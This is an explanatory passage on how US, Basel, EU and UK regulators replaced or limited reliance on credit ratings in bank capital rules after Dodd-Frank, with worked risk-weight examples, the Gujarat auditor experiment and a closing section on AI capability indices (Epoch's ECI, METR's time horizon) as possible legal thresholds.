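Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010, gave each federal agency a year to find every regulation that required an assessment of a security's creditworthiness and every reference to credit ratings. The agency then had to replace the references with whatever standard it considered appropriate.

The order did not affect state insurance rules or private contracts, such as loans whose terms depend on the borrower's credit rating. Investors could still use ratings and banks could still consult them, but federal rules could no longer require banks to do so.

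In 2011 the Federal Reserve said a good substitute for credit ratings would respond quickly to new information, separate risky assets from safe ones and produce consistent results across banks, without costing small banks too much or creating new ways to game the rules. The Fed also conceded that supervisors generally lack the resources to rate individual assets. Nobody found a single standard that met all these criteria, so the Fed and the other two federal bank regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), adopted a different substitute for each kind of asset.

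### Country risk classes for governments and foreign banks

For loans to foreign governments, the regulators turned to the OECD, whose membership had determined risk weights under Basel I. Since 1999 the OECD has sorted countries into eight risk classes, from 0 (safest) to 7. It starts with the result of a statistical model, then adjusts it for political and other risks that the model doesn't fully capture. The classes help set interest rates on export credit, the loans that governments provide or support to help foreigners buy their countries' goods.

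The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) attaches these risk weights to the classes:

| Country's OECD class | Loan to its government | Loan to a bank based there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 to 6 | 100% | 150% |
| 7 | 150% | 150% |
| No class, OECD member | 0% | 20% |
| No class, not an OECD member | 100% | 100% |
| Government defaulted in the past five years | 150% | 150% |

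The rules assign a risk weight of 0% to the US government and 20% to American banks, without using a country risk class. A foreign bank's own condition doesn't affect its weight, so lending to the strongest bank in a country normally requires the same capital as lending to the weakest.

An OECD class is still an outside organization's opinion of credit risk. The regulators decided they could use the classes because, in their view, Congress had not meant section 939A to cover organizations such as the OECD. There is a practical case for treating the OECD differently from rating agencies, since a borrowing government doesn't hire it or choose it over a more lenient competitor. The classes are also free, public and regularly updated for more than 150 countries.

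However, the OECD runs the classification system for export credit and can change it without considering banks. In August 2012 the regulators published a rule for banks' trading positions that used the classes and generally treated debt from an unclassified country as if it had a weight of 100%. The OECD then stopped classifying certain high-income countries that had been in class 0. This made no practical difference to export credit, but under the bank rule it would have moved some of the world's safest government debt from the lowest capital charge to a much higher one. The Federal Reserve's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines* (2013) fixed the rule by giving OECD members without a class a weight of zero. A law that tied duties to an AI benchmark built for research would face the same risk, because the benchmark's owners could retire or redesign it.

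The episode also showed that the OECD had never used its model to classify high-income members and euro area countries. The export credit system gave them a zero by convention, and the corrected American rule turned that classification into a capital charge of zero.

### How the rule would have treated Greece

Greece was a high-income OECD member that used the euro. In March 2012 it had private creditors exchange roughly €200 billion of bonds for new ones with 53.5% less face value. The current American capital rule was not yet in force, but one can calculate what it would have required and compare that with Basel's weights for S&P's grades.

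| Date | Event | Weight under the American rule | Weight under Basel's rating bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2010 | S&P lowers Greece to BB+ | 0% | 100% |
| June 2011 | S&P lowers Greece to CCC | 0% | 150% |
| March 2012 | Greece restructures its bonds | 150% | 150% |
| Late July 2020 | Five years have passed since Greece cleared its arrears to the International Monetary Fund | 0% | 100% (S&P grade BB-) |

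A bank with $100 million of Greek bonds would have needed no capital for them until the restructuring, and $12 million of capital afterwards. Under rules that used ratings, it would have needed $8 million almost two years before the loss.

Once a government defaults, the rule applies the 150% weight immediately and keeps it for five years. The Federal Reserve's definition of default includes missed payments and any restructuring, voluntary or not, that leaves a government not paying on the original terms. A bank therefore could not have avoided the higher weight by calling the Greek exchange voluntary. Greece also fell behind on payments to the International Monetary Fund in the summer of 2015, which appears to meet the definition and would have restarted the five years. When that period ended, the weight would have dropped directly from 150% to zero while Greece was still rated below investment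 grade.

Ratings would not have protected banks everywhere, because Basel lets supervisors set lower risk weights for government debt in local currency. European banks could hold Greek bonds at a zero risk weight despite the downgrades.

### One weight for almost every company

Loans to nearly every company have a risk weight of 100%, whatever the company's financial condition. Basel I used the same weight, and American banks had never adopted Basel II's rating bands for ordinary company loans. Section 939A therefore stopped regulators from adopting Basel's finer scale, rather than removing one that banks already used.

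The risk weight rises to 150% for any part of a loan not covered by a guarantee or collateral once payment is 90 days late. Until then, a bank needs $8 million of capital for a $100 million loan to a company rated either A or B, although S&P's average one-year default rate is 0.05% for A and 2.93% for B. The Federal Reserve warned Congress in 2011 that when assets of different risk share a weight, banks have a reason to hold the riskier ones.

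Suppose that, after funding costs, the bank earns $1 million a year on the A-rated loan and $3.5 million on the B-rated loan, and that it loses half of any loan that defaults.

| $100 million loan | Company rated A | Company rated B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income after expected losses | $0.98 million | $2.04 million |
| Return on capital with a flat 100% weight | 12% | 25% |
| Return on capital with Basel's 2017 weights (50% and 150%) | 24% | 17% |

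The flat weight makes the B-rated loan look twice as profitable, while Basel's weights make it look less profitable. The margins are invented, and a real bank must also consider its own lending limits, its examiners and a leverage ratio. The largest banks also face a further capital requirement from the Fed's yearly stress tests, which estimate losses in a severe recession. But the flat weight matters even for banks that also use their own models, because they must meet the standardized requirement or the model-based one, whichever is higher. In a letter, bank trade groups quote the regulators' finding that the standardized requirement is usually higher (Bank Policy Institute and others, 2026).

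Under the flat risk weight, a company gains nothing by shopping for a better rating, a downgrade doesn't force its banks to find more capital, and no rating agency's opinion has regulatory force. The rule has these advantages because it ignores credit ratings, even though they have ranked the risk of ordinary companies correctly for decades.

### The bank's own test of investment grade

The Comptroller's 1936 ruling used the rating agencies' manuals to limit which bonds a bank could buy. The OCC's *Alternatives to the Use of External Credit Ratings in the Regulations* (2012) announced a replacement standard that took effect in January 2013. A security is now investment grade if its issuer has an "adequate capacity" to meet its commitments for the projected life of the investment. To conclude that the issuer has this capacity, the bank must find that the risk of default is low and that the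 bank can expect full and timely repayment.

A bank may use ratings as evidence but may not rely on them exclusively, so a bond in an agency's top four grades no longer qualifies automatically. A bank may also decide without looking at a rating. The OCC expects banks to do more analysis for complicated securities than for simple ones and to keep reviewing what they own. The Comptroller had given California's bankers much the same advice in 1936.

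On paper, the test reduces mechanistic reliance on ratings, but a small bank with no credit analysts might still start from the rating, add a page of notes and reach the same answer. The test also leaves the judgment to the bank, which has an interest in the result because it wants to buy the bond. That conflict is fairly mild when the judgment only determines whether the bank may own a security, since the bank bears the loss if it is wrong. It becomes more serious when the same judgment determines how much of the loss the bank's owners must be ready to absorb.

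### A formula for securitizations

Securitizations needed the biggest change, because the old capital rules had used ratings mainly for these securities. The replacement, called the simplified supervisory formula approach or SSFA, calculates a weight from the loans in the pool and the tranche's place in the order of losses. The eCFR's *Simplified supervisory formula approach (SSFA) and the gross-up approach* (2026), part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists five inputs:

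- KG is the average capital requirement for the loans in the pool, as if the bank held them directly. For loans with a weight of 100%, KG is 0.08.
- W is the share of the pool in serious trouble: at least 90 days late, in default, bankruptcy or foreclosure, already repossessed, or with payments deferred for 90 days or more. Some deferrals that were part of the original contract, as with student loans, don't count.
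- A, the attachment point, is the share of the pool that must be lost before the tranche starts to lose money.
- D, the detachment point, is the share that must be lost before the tranche is worthless.
- p is a constant that adds capital for the extra risks of securitization. It is 0.5 for ordinary securitizations and 1.5 for resecuritizations, such as CDOs made from tranches of other deals.

The first step adjusts the pool's capital requirement for troubled loans, by treating each as if it needed capital equal to half its value:

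KA = (1 − W) × KG + 0.5 × W

Any part of the tranche that would absorb losses below KA gets a weight of 1,250%, so the bank must fund it entirely with capital. The weight for the part above KA comes from an exponential curve that falls as the tranche moves further from the first losses:

a = −1 ÷ (p × KA)

u = D − KA

l = A − KA, or zero if that is negative

K = (e^(a × u) − e^(a × l)) ÷ (a × (u − l))

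risk weight = K × 1,250%

If a tranche lies on both sides of KA, its risk weight is the average of the risk weights of its two parts, weighted by size. The minimum risk weight for any tranche is 20%.

Take the tranche from the Central Bank of the UAE's example, which starts to lose money when the pool has lost 5% and is worthless at 30%. Suppose that the pool contains company loans with a weight of 100% and that none is in trouble. KA is then 0.08. The tranche covers 25% of the pool, and the 3% that lies below KA is 12% of the tranche. For the other 88%:

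a = −1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.08) = −25

u = 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22, and l = 0

K = (e^(−5.5) − 1) ÷ (−25 × 0.22) = 0.181

risk weight of this part = 0.181 × 1,250% = 226%

The risk weight for the whole tranche is (12% × 1,250%) + (88% × 226%), or about 349%. A bank holding $100 million of the tranche needs about $28 million of capital. Basel's ratings method gave a weight of about 373% for the same tranche if it was rated BB+ and had two years to maturity, so the two methods can give similar results.

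If 5% of the loans fall into serious trouble, KA rises to 0.101 and the risk weight rises to about 503%, without any action by a rating agency. The bank's data must be no more than 91 days old, and a bank that lacks the data must apply a 1,250% weight. The FDIC (2024) offers banks a calculator to reduce the work and describes the five inputs as typically easy to obtain.

Banks without large trading businesses can use the simpler gross-up approach if they apply it to all their securitizations, with a few exceptions. It requires capital for the tranche and everything senior to it, at the average weight of the loans. In the example, a bank that owned the whole tranche would hold 25% of the pool but need capital for 95% of it, which gives a weight of 380%.

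### What the formula would have required before 2008

The SSFA would have been far stricter than ratings for the securities that did the most damage. For example, a pool of prudently made mortgages in which no borrower has yet fallen behind has a weight of 50%, so its KG is 0.04.

| Security | Weight under the SSFA | Weight under the old American rule |
|---|---|---|
| Senior tranche, safe until the pool has lost 20% | 20% | 20% if rated AAA |
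| Thin tranche that absorbs losses from 3% to 5% | 1,117% | 200% if rated BB, less with a better grade |
| Top 80% of a CDO made from such thin tranches | 1,244% | 20% if rated AAA |

The CDO's underlying tranches already require capital equal to about 89% of their value, and repackaging them doesn't remove that requirement. A bank holding $100 million of the CDO's top tranche would need $99.5 million of capital, whereas an AAA rating reduced the requirement to $1.6 million.

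For the ordinary senior tranche, however, the formula would have produced the same result as the AAA grade. It accounts for the tranche's position but reflects little about the quality of the loans until borrowers stop paying. Two pools of mortgages with the same risk weight have the same KG, even if one lender checked incomes carefully and the other barely checked them. An arranger could therefore fill a pool with the riskiest loans that qualify for a given risk weight, much as arrangers once chose loans to suit the agencies' models.

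W corrects for this only after loans have started to go bad. Suppose a senior tranche of the company-loan pool above absorbs losses only once they exceed 30% of the pool. More than 17% of the loans would have to be in serious trouble before the tranche's risk weight rose above the 20% minimum.

The formula also has no input for how likely loans are to default together. The agencies' assumption about this likelihood ruined their CDO ratings. OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2026) describes p as only a proxy for it. A pool of loans spread across the country and one concentrated in a single city get the same p. The minimum weight is partly meant to cover risks that the formula leaves out.

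### Evidence from insurers and from ratings after 2010

How removing ratings affected banks is hard to measure. The new weights took effect alongside a wider increase in capital requirements after the crisis, so a change in what banks held could have had several causes.

Insurance is a cleaner test of replacing ratings, although section 939A didn't require the change there. In 2009 the NAIC, the state regulators' association, stopped using ratings for insurers' residential mortgage securities and hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate the losses on each one. BlackRock began doing the same for commercial mortgage securities in 2010. Because the NAIC chose both firms, insurers could not look for one that would give more favorable estimates.

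The new rule compared the modeled losses with the value of the security in each insurer's accounts. Suppose a bond with a face value of $100 was rated CCC, its modeled repayment was $70, and the insurer had already written it down to $70. Under the ratings-based rule, a life insurer needed capital equal to 23% of that $70, or about $16. Under the new rule, the bond went into the safest category because the model showed no further loss, and the insurer needed only 0.4%, or 28 cents. But capital is supposed to cover losses beyond those expected, and a bond like this could easily repay $50 instead of $70.

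In a 2013 working paper, *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking*, Bo Becker and Marcus Opp calculated that insurers' capital requirements for these securities had fallen to $3.7 billion by 2012, compared with $19.4 billion under the old system. In *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (2022), Becker, Opp and Farzad Saidi compared insurers' handling of downgraded mortgage securities with their handling of other downgraded assets, whose capital rules hadn't changed. After the reform, insurers became much more likely to keep the mortgage securities, especially if they were short of capital. They also crowded other investors out of new issues of high-yield mortgage securities.

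Keeping a downgraded bond can be sensible, since a forced sale in a falling market locks in a loss. It is harder to justify the insurers' purchases of newly issued high-yield bonds that way. Replacing the agencies with modelers the regulator chose removed one conflict of interest, but insurers still had too little capital to absorb unexpected losses because of how the rule converted the modelers' estimates into capital requirements.

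*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), by Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang, found no sign that ratings of American corporate bonds became more accurate after the act passed in July 2010, although Partnoy's argument implies that removing ratings from the law might improve them. Agencies gave lower grades and more false warnings, meaning speculative grades for issuers that did not default within a year. Bond prices also reacted less to downgrades. These changes were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share and where, by the study's reasoning, Moody's and S&P had more reputation to protect.

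This is weak evidence about section 939A in particular, because the same act also made it easier to sue the agencies and increased the SEC's power over them, and either change could make an agency cautious. The study's data also end in 2012, before the OCC's new investment-grade test took effect and before banks had to use the new capital weights. The findings do suggest that putting an agency under more legal pressure and reducing its legal privilege does not necessarily make it more accurate quickly.

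### The 2023 and 2026 proposals

Regulators have since tried to distinguish between safer and riskier companies, which the flat company weight does not do, without bringing ratings back. In July 2023 the three agencies proposed that banks with at least $100 billion of assets apply a 65% weight to investment-grade companies with publicly traded securities. The bank would judge whether a company was investment grade, and outsiders could check whether its securities were publicly traded. Banks objected that the listing requirement penalized sound private companies. The agencies never adopted the 2023 plan. In March 2026 they published new proposals, which the law firm Debevoise (2026) calls a "re-proposal", with comments due by June 18.

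Under one of the new plan's two parts, the largest banks would use an "expanded risk-based approach" and stop using their own statistical models to set capital for credit risk. According to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*, the capital requirement for a company loan would depend on the borrower's "assessed creditworthiness". Investment-grade companies would again have a risk weight of 65%. The agencies estimate, according to Mondaq, that about 53% of company exposures on the largest banks' balance sheets would qualify for that weight.

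This would make the investment-grade line more important than it is under Basel's rating bands. If a bank reclassified a company from just above the line to just below it, the capital required for a $100 million loan would rise from $5.2 million to $8 million, an increase of 54%, compared with 33% under Basel's bands. The bank itself would decide when a company had crossed the line, even though that decision would change its required capital by $2.8 million. Two banks could classify the same company differently, and supervisors would have to notice the discrepancy.

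The trade groups want to extend the role of the bank's judgment. Under the current definition, certain guarantors count only if they have an investment-grade debt security outstanding. In their letter, the groups ask regulators to accept a guarantor that is itself investment grade, even if it has no such security.

Smaller banks would keep a single weight for companies, reduced from 100% to 95%. The agencies estimated that the expanded approach would give these banks' company loans an average weight of 85%. They added about 10 points for operational risk, such as fraud and system failures, because the simpler rules have no separate capital requirement for it. They considered a finer scale too complicated for banks of this size. The SSFA would continue under another name with few changes, although its minimum weight would fall from 20% to 15% for ordinary securitizations and rise to 100% for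 resecuritizations.

Smaller banks could choose the expanded approach instead. Regulators estimate that a third of banks below the four largest size categories would reduce their capital requirements by 5% to 10% if they did, according to Debevoise. Banks with many investment-grade borrowers would gain most from switching, while those with riskier borrowers could keep the flat weight. This is a milder form of rating shopping, in which banks choose between two official rules instead of between rating agencies. The option is limited because a bank that switches must permanently count most unrealized gains and losses on its securities in its capital.

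## Reforms that keep ratings but limit reliance on them

Most countries outside the United States still let banks look up risk weights by credit rating. Their regulators have tried to make banks question the ratings they use and to make agencies rate more carefully.

### What mechanistic reliance means

In October 2010, three months after Congress ordered federal agencies to stop using ratings, the Financial Stability Board's *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2010) set a similar but looser goal for the world's largest economies. The board wanted to end mechanistic reliance, which means applying an outside grade automatically, without independent judgment. For example, a fund relies on a rating mechanistically if it must sell a bond on the day it falls to BB, while a bank that reads an agency's report and also studies the borrower's accounts before deciding is using the rating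 as one input.

The board thought that "hard wiring" ratings into laws caused cliff effects and herding, because a single downgrade could make many investors sell the same bond at once. It also thought that official use of ratings had weakened banks' own ability to assess credit. Its principles also covered private contracts, such as agreements that let one party demand collateral when the other is downgraded. In September 2008, downgrades of the insurer AIG allowed its trading partners to demand billions of dollars in extra collateral when it was already short of cash.

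Regulators were to remove references to ratings "wherever possible", but only after finding a safe alternative. Meanwhile, they could limit the share of a bank's portfolio that relied solely on ratings, or require more capital for investments the bank had not assessed itself. Small banks would have to understand the assets that could seriously hurt them, but would not need to analyze every asset.

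The board also encouraged banks to use their own models to set capital, but warned supervisors that banks might then grade borrowers more generously than the agencies did. Alternatives to ratings proved hard to find. In a later progress report, quoted by Investment Executive, the board said that authorities "need to accelerate work" on ending mechanistic reliance on ratings.

### Basel's attempt to do without ratings

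In December 2014 the Basel Committee proposed to stop using ratings for loans to companies and banks. Its *Revisions to the Standardised Approach for credit risk* would instead have based each risk weight on two figures from the borrower's accounts.

| Borrower | First figure | Second figure | Range of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Revenue | Total assets divided by equity | 60% to 300% |
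| Bank | High-quality capital divided by risk-weighted assets | Share of loans and securities in arrears, after provisions for losses | 30% to 300% |

A borrower can't shop for a better revenue figure, and a supervisor can check the arithmetic. The committee also reported that its two figures for banks predicted bank failures better than the existing ratings-based method. However, its sample included unrated banks, so the test partly compared the new figures with having no rating. For companies, it conceded that ratings "may be good predictors of corporate defaults" but objected that few companies have one, which leaves most company loans with a flat risk weight.

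The same figure can mean different things for different borrowers. If a water utility and a fashion chain had the same revenue, and each had $100 million of assets and $20 million of equity, they would get the same risk weight, even though the utility is much less likely to lose its customers. The committee acknowledged that normal levels of debt vary between industries and countries. It also acknowledged that a bank whose supervisor made it hold extra capital, perhaps because of its particular risks, would look safer than its peers and get a lower weight.

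Missing data caused the most trouble. A bank that did not publish the two figures under the latest Basel definitions would get a risk weight of 300%, and many countries had not adopted those definitions. The World Bank (2015) surveyed supervisors in 53 jurisdictions, about three-quarters of them low- or middle-income, and warned that the risk weight for a loan between two local banks could jump from 20% to 300%. That would raise the capital requirement on a $100 million loan from $1.6 million to $24 million.

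Among the supervisors who answered each question, 32 of 43 expected materially higher capital requirements, and 39 of 51 thought the new method was not, or probably not, simpler than the old one. Most based their answers on judgment rather than calculations, and the committee had said its weights were provisional. But lower weights would not have solved the problems with missing data.

Risk Control Limited (2015) found it "troubling" that the proposed risk weights differed so much from those based on ratings. The strength of that objection depends on how accurate the ratings are. It has some force for ordinary companies, whose ratings have ranked default risk well, but would have had little for the mortgage securities of 2006.

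Within a year, the Basel Committee dropped its proposal to remove ratings completely. According to its *Revisions to the Standardised Approach for credit risk* (2015), respondents had suggested that complete removal was "unnecessary and undesirable", and the committee would bring ratings back "in a non-mechanistic manner". Fitch Ratings (2016), which had an obvious interest in the outcome, called the new plan a "significant improvement".

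### Two methods and a one-way check

The final version, the Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017), has one method for countries that allow ratings in capital rules and another for countries that don't. The second was necessary because the Dodd-Frank Act prevented American regulators from using the first, as Inside Mortgage Finance's *Basel Proposes Credit Ratings to Gauge Certain Credit Risk* noted.

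| Borrower | Where the law allows ratings | Where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Rated company | 20% to 150%, by grade | 65% if investment grade in the bank's judgment, otherwise 100% |
| Unrated company | 100% | Same as for a rated company |
| Small company without a rating | 85% | 85% |
| Rated bank | 20% to 150%, by grade | 40%, 75% or 150%, by class |
| Unrated bank | 40%, 75% or 150%, by class | 40%, 75% or 150%, by class |

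To qualify for the 65% weight, a company or its parent must also have securities listed on a recognized exchange. Capital requirements vary less between companies under the second method. A $100 million loan to a listed company rated AA needs $1.6 million of capital under the first method and $5.2 million under the second. The same loan to a company rated B needs $12 million under the first and normally $8 million under the second.

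The three classes for banks penalize missing information less than the 2014 plan did. A borrowing bank whose minimum capital requirements are not public must go in the bottom class, which has a risk weight of 150% rather than the 2014 plan's 300%. A bank also goes in that class if its auditor doubts that it can stay in business. Borrowing banks can meet their own country's capital rules instead of recalculating everything under Basel's.

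Banks that use ratings must now also examine borrowers themselves at least once a year, a process called due diligence. If a bank finds more risk than the rating implies, it must move the borrower at least one risk-weight band higher. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision says due diligence "must never result in the application of a lower risk weight".

Suppose a bank has lent $100 million to a company rated AA-, and its analysts discover that the company is about to lose its main customer. The loan's risk weight must rise from 20% to at least 50%, which raises the capital requirement from $1.6 million to at least $4 million. If the analysts had found that the company was safer than its rating suggested, the requirement would have stayed the same.

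This asymmetry stops a bank from using its own optimism to reduce its required capital, but it also gives the bank little reason to analyse the company carefully, because the analysis can only raise that requirement, in this case by $2.4 million. A careful bank may still want to know the risk, since it will bear the loss if the company fails, but a bank short of capital might prefer a brief report that agrees with the agency. Supervisors are supposed to check the quality of the analysis and act if it is poor, so the rule works only if they can tell a real analysis from a copied one.

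The due diligence requirement does not apply to loans to governments and most public bodies. Banks can still apply a government's grade automatically.

### How Europe and Britain apply the rules

The European Union has applied its version of the 2017 credit rules since January 1, 2025. EU law has required banks since 2013 not to rely "solely or mechanistically" on ratings. The bigger difficulty in Europe is that many sound companies have no rating because they borrow from banks and have never issued bonds. The 2017 rules made lending to these companies more expensive for banks that use their own models. A bank's modeled risk-weighted assets must eventually be at least 72.5% of what the standardized approach would give, and that approach assigns a 100% risk weight to even an excellent unrated company.

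European lawmakers therefore let these banks use a 65% risk weight in the floor calculation until the end of 2032 for unrated companies whose estimated chance of default is at most 0.5% a year. The banks make these estimates themselves, so the concession replaces some of the reliance on ratings with reliance on the banks' own judgment.

In Britain, the new rules take effect on January 1, 2027, except those on internal models for market risk, which take effect a year later. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, postponed the start by a year because it was unclear when other major jurisdictions would act and because of concerns about competitiveness and growth, according to its *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026).

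In *Basel 3.1*, an article for the accounting firm Grant Thornton, Pithia describes the British due diligence requirements as a way to reduce mechanistic reliance on ratings, but says they may raise banks' costs. Britain also lets banks use a risk weight of 65% for unrated companies they judge investment grade and 135% for other unrated companies, instead of Basel's 100% for both.

The British split removes much of the reward for avoiding a bad rating. A $100 million loan to a weak unrated company requires $10.8 million of capital under the split, compared with $8 million under Basel's rule. The same loan requires $12 million if the company is rated B. The split also creates a smaller anomaly among stronger companies, because a company rated BBB has a risk weight of 75% but could have 65% if it were unrated. Because the bank judges how strong an unrated company is, supervisors again have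 to watch for generous judgments.

### Inspecting the agencies and making them liable

Other reforms tried to change the agencies. The Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to examine every registered agency each year. In the European Union, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has registered and supervised agencies since 2011. ESMA can inspect and fine them but, like the SEC, can't tell them what ratings to give.

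Regulators have caught misconduct through inspections, but usually years late. In January 2015, S&P agreed to pay the SEC more than $58 million over its ratings of commercial mortgage securities. The SEC found that in 2011, soon after the financial crisis, S&P had used a more lenient method than the one it described to investors. S&P also agreed to stop rating one major type of these securities for a year, which took away business the lenient method had helped it win. In 2022, S&P paid another $20 million because its sales staff had pressed analysts over the rating of a mortgage deal in 2017. S&P had reported that case itself, which suggests that its internal controls had improved, although analysts still faced commercial pressure.

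European disclosure rules address rating shopping. An agency must disclose which issuers and securities it has looked at for an initial review or preliminary rating, even if the issuer then hires another agency. Investors can find out that an issuer consulted an agency without hiring it, but not what rating the agency would have given.

The attempt to increase American agencies' liability backfired within days. An SEC rule had protected them from being sued as experts when an issuer printed their ratings in a bond's registration documents. The Dodd-Frank Act repealed this protection in July 2010, and the large agencies responded by refusing to let issuers print their ratings. But another SEC rule required the documents for publicly sold asset-backed securities to include ratings. New issues stalled, and the SEC quickly let issuers leave the ratings out, first for six months and then indefinitely.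 The repeal is still law, but agencies avoid the liability by withholding their consent.

Since 2013, European investors have been able to sue a rating agency that breaks the EU's rules intentionally or through gross negligence, if the breach affected a rating and they relied on that rating reasonably and with due care. The reliance condition is in tension with the effort to reduce reliance on ratings, because investors who trusted the rating alone to a greater degree have weaker claims.

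### Rotation and double ratings in the European Union

A rating agency that can keep an issuer as a client for decades has a reason to please it. In 2011 the European Commission proposed to make most issuers change agencies every few years. A fixed end date reduces what an agency can gain by inflating a rating, and the next agency may expose the previous one's mistakes. But a new agency knows less about the issuer, and every change gives the issuer another chance to shop for a higher rating.

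Lawmakers narrowed the rotation proposal to resecuritizations, which hardly anyone was issuing by then, and set a four-year limit. The Commission decided in 2016 not to extend rotation to other securities, and a separate EU law has banned most new resecuritizations since 2019, so rotation has barely been tested.

The double-rating rule applies more widely. Since 2013, an issuer that wants a rating for a securitization in the EU has had to hire at least two independent agencies. It must also consider hiring an agency with less than 10% of the market, but it can decline if it records the decision.

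How much a second rating helps depends on which one a bank must use, and Basel requires the worse of the two. Suppose again that honest agencies make independent errors with standard deviation σ, and that an issuer consults several agencies and publishes the two most favorable ratings.

| Agencies consulted | Average bias if one rating is enough | Average bias if two are required and the worse counts |
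|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ too high | 0.56σ too low |
| 3 | 0.85σ too high | None |
| 4 | 1.03σ too high | 0.30σ too high |
| 5 | 1.16σ too high | 0.50σ too high |

Ratings shopping would inflate grades on average only if an issuer consulted at least four agencies, and the three largest agencies still dominate the market. The rule is much less effective against catering, which inflates both published grades.

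### The Franken amendment

None of these measures stops issuers from choosing their rating agencies. In May 2010, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have ended that choice for the first rating of each securitization. A board overseen by the SEC, with a majority of members representing investors, would have assigned the agency. The board could have used a lottery or a formula, and could have given accurate agencies more work. The issuer would still have paid, but it could no longer have threatened to take its business elsewhere.

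House and Senate negotiators removed the board from the final law. They told the SEC to study the idea and then to create Franken's system unless it found a better one. The SEC's staff published the study in December 2012. The SEC held a public discussion in May 2013 but has never adopted an assignment system.

One serious objection was that an agency with a guaranteed share of the work might have less reason to improve. Another was that investors might treat an officially assigned rating as the government's endorsement, which would deepen the reliance the rest of the law was trying to reduce. The weakness that SEC staff identified, that issuers could buy extra ratings, would matter less if a capital rule required banks to use either the assigned rating or the worst one available.

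Rewarding accuracy would also have been slow, because a board can't tell whether a AAA rating was right until years later, and the worst errors may appear only in a crisis.

### The Gujarat experiment

Economists have tested random assignment on private pollution auditors, though no regulator has tested it on credit ratings. The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, much as an issuer chooses and pays a rating agency.

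Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for some factories. Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the rest under the old one for the two years of the experiment, 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts:

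- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent institutions repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, at the same place and soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors whose reports were closer to the engineers' readings earned more.

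The engineers also checked factories under the old system, which showed how honest ordinary audits were. Auditors reported that 7% of these factories broke the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke. The engineers found that 59% did, so at least 52% of the factories were getting a false pass. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain as honest error because random mistakes would not cluster there.

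Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. Since their skills were the same in both, this is strong evidence that the incentives changed the reports.

By the end of the experiment, factories under the new system had also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others. This average reduction was modest and came mainly from the worst polluters, which fits the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme cases. Accurate reports helped because the regulator was prepared to act on them. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors.

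The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment alone might have achieved little if factories could still bribe the auditors assigned to them, and repeat measurements might have worked even if factories had chosen their own auditors. Franken's board would have assigned the agencies, but it would have had no equivalent of the engineers. Two years is also a short time for auditors and factories to find ways around a new system.

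The repeat measurements worked because an engineer could return to the same chimney within weeks and measure the same thing. A credit rating is a forecast, so nobody can check it this way, but an evaluator can repeat a test of an AI model. The Gujarat results therefore apply more directly to proposals to assign auditors to AI developers than to the Franken amendment.

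## How an AI capability score is made and whether it could set a legal tier

Repeating a test can show whether an evaluator reported the results honestly, but someone still has to turn those results into a number that a law could use. Two widely cited scores do this differently. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organization Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, uses a single collection of tasks and expresses a model's ability in terms of how long tasks take people.

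### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A score of 60% on a hard benchmark may reflect more ability than 90% on an easy one, and different models are often scored on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, deals with this by placing many benchmarks on one scale. The statistical method comes from education, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams.

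Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index estimates one number for each model, its ability, and two for each benchmark. A benchmark's difficulty is the ability at which a model should score 50%. Its slope is how quickly the expected score rises around that point:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ability of 150 should score about 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Rearranging the formula gives the ability that a score implies:

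ability = difficulty + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ slope

WeirdML: 145.4 + ln(0.59 ÷ 0.41) ÷ 0.08 ≈ 150

ARC-AGI: 145.4 + ln(0.72 ÷ 0.28) ÷ 0.21 ≈ 150

Real results are less consistent, so Epoch estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. It publishes an average estimate for each model with a 90% credible interval, a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical assumptions are right. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%.

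The scale has no natural zero. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. A model that scores 160 is half as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A lawmaker would need other evidence to decide whether that model is dangerous.

The leading models have similar scores. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives scores of 166 to GPT-6 Astra, 164 to Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

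### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a method with four main steps:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark automatically.
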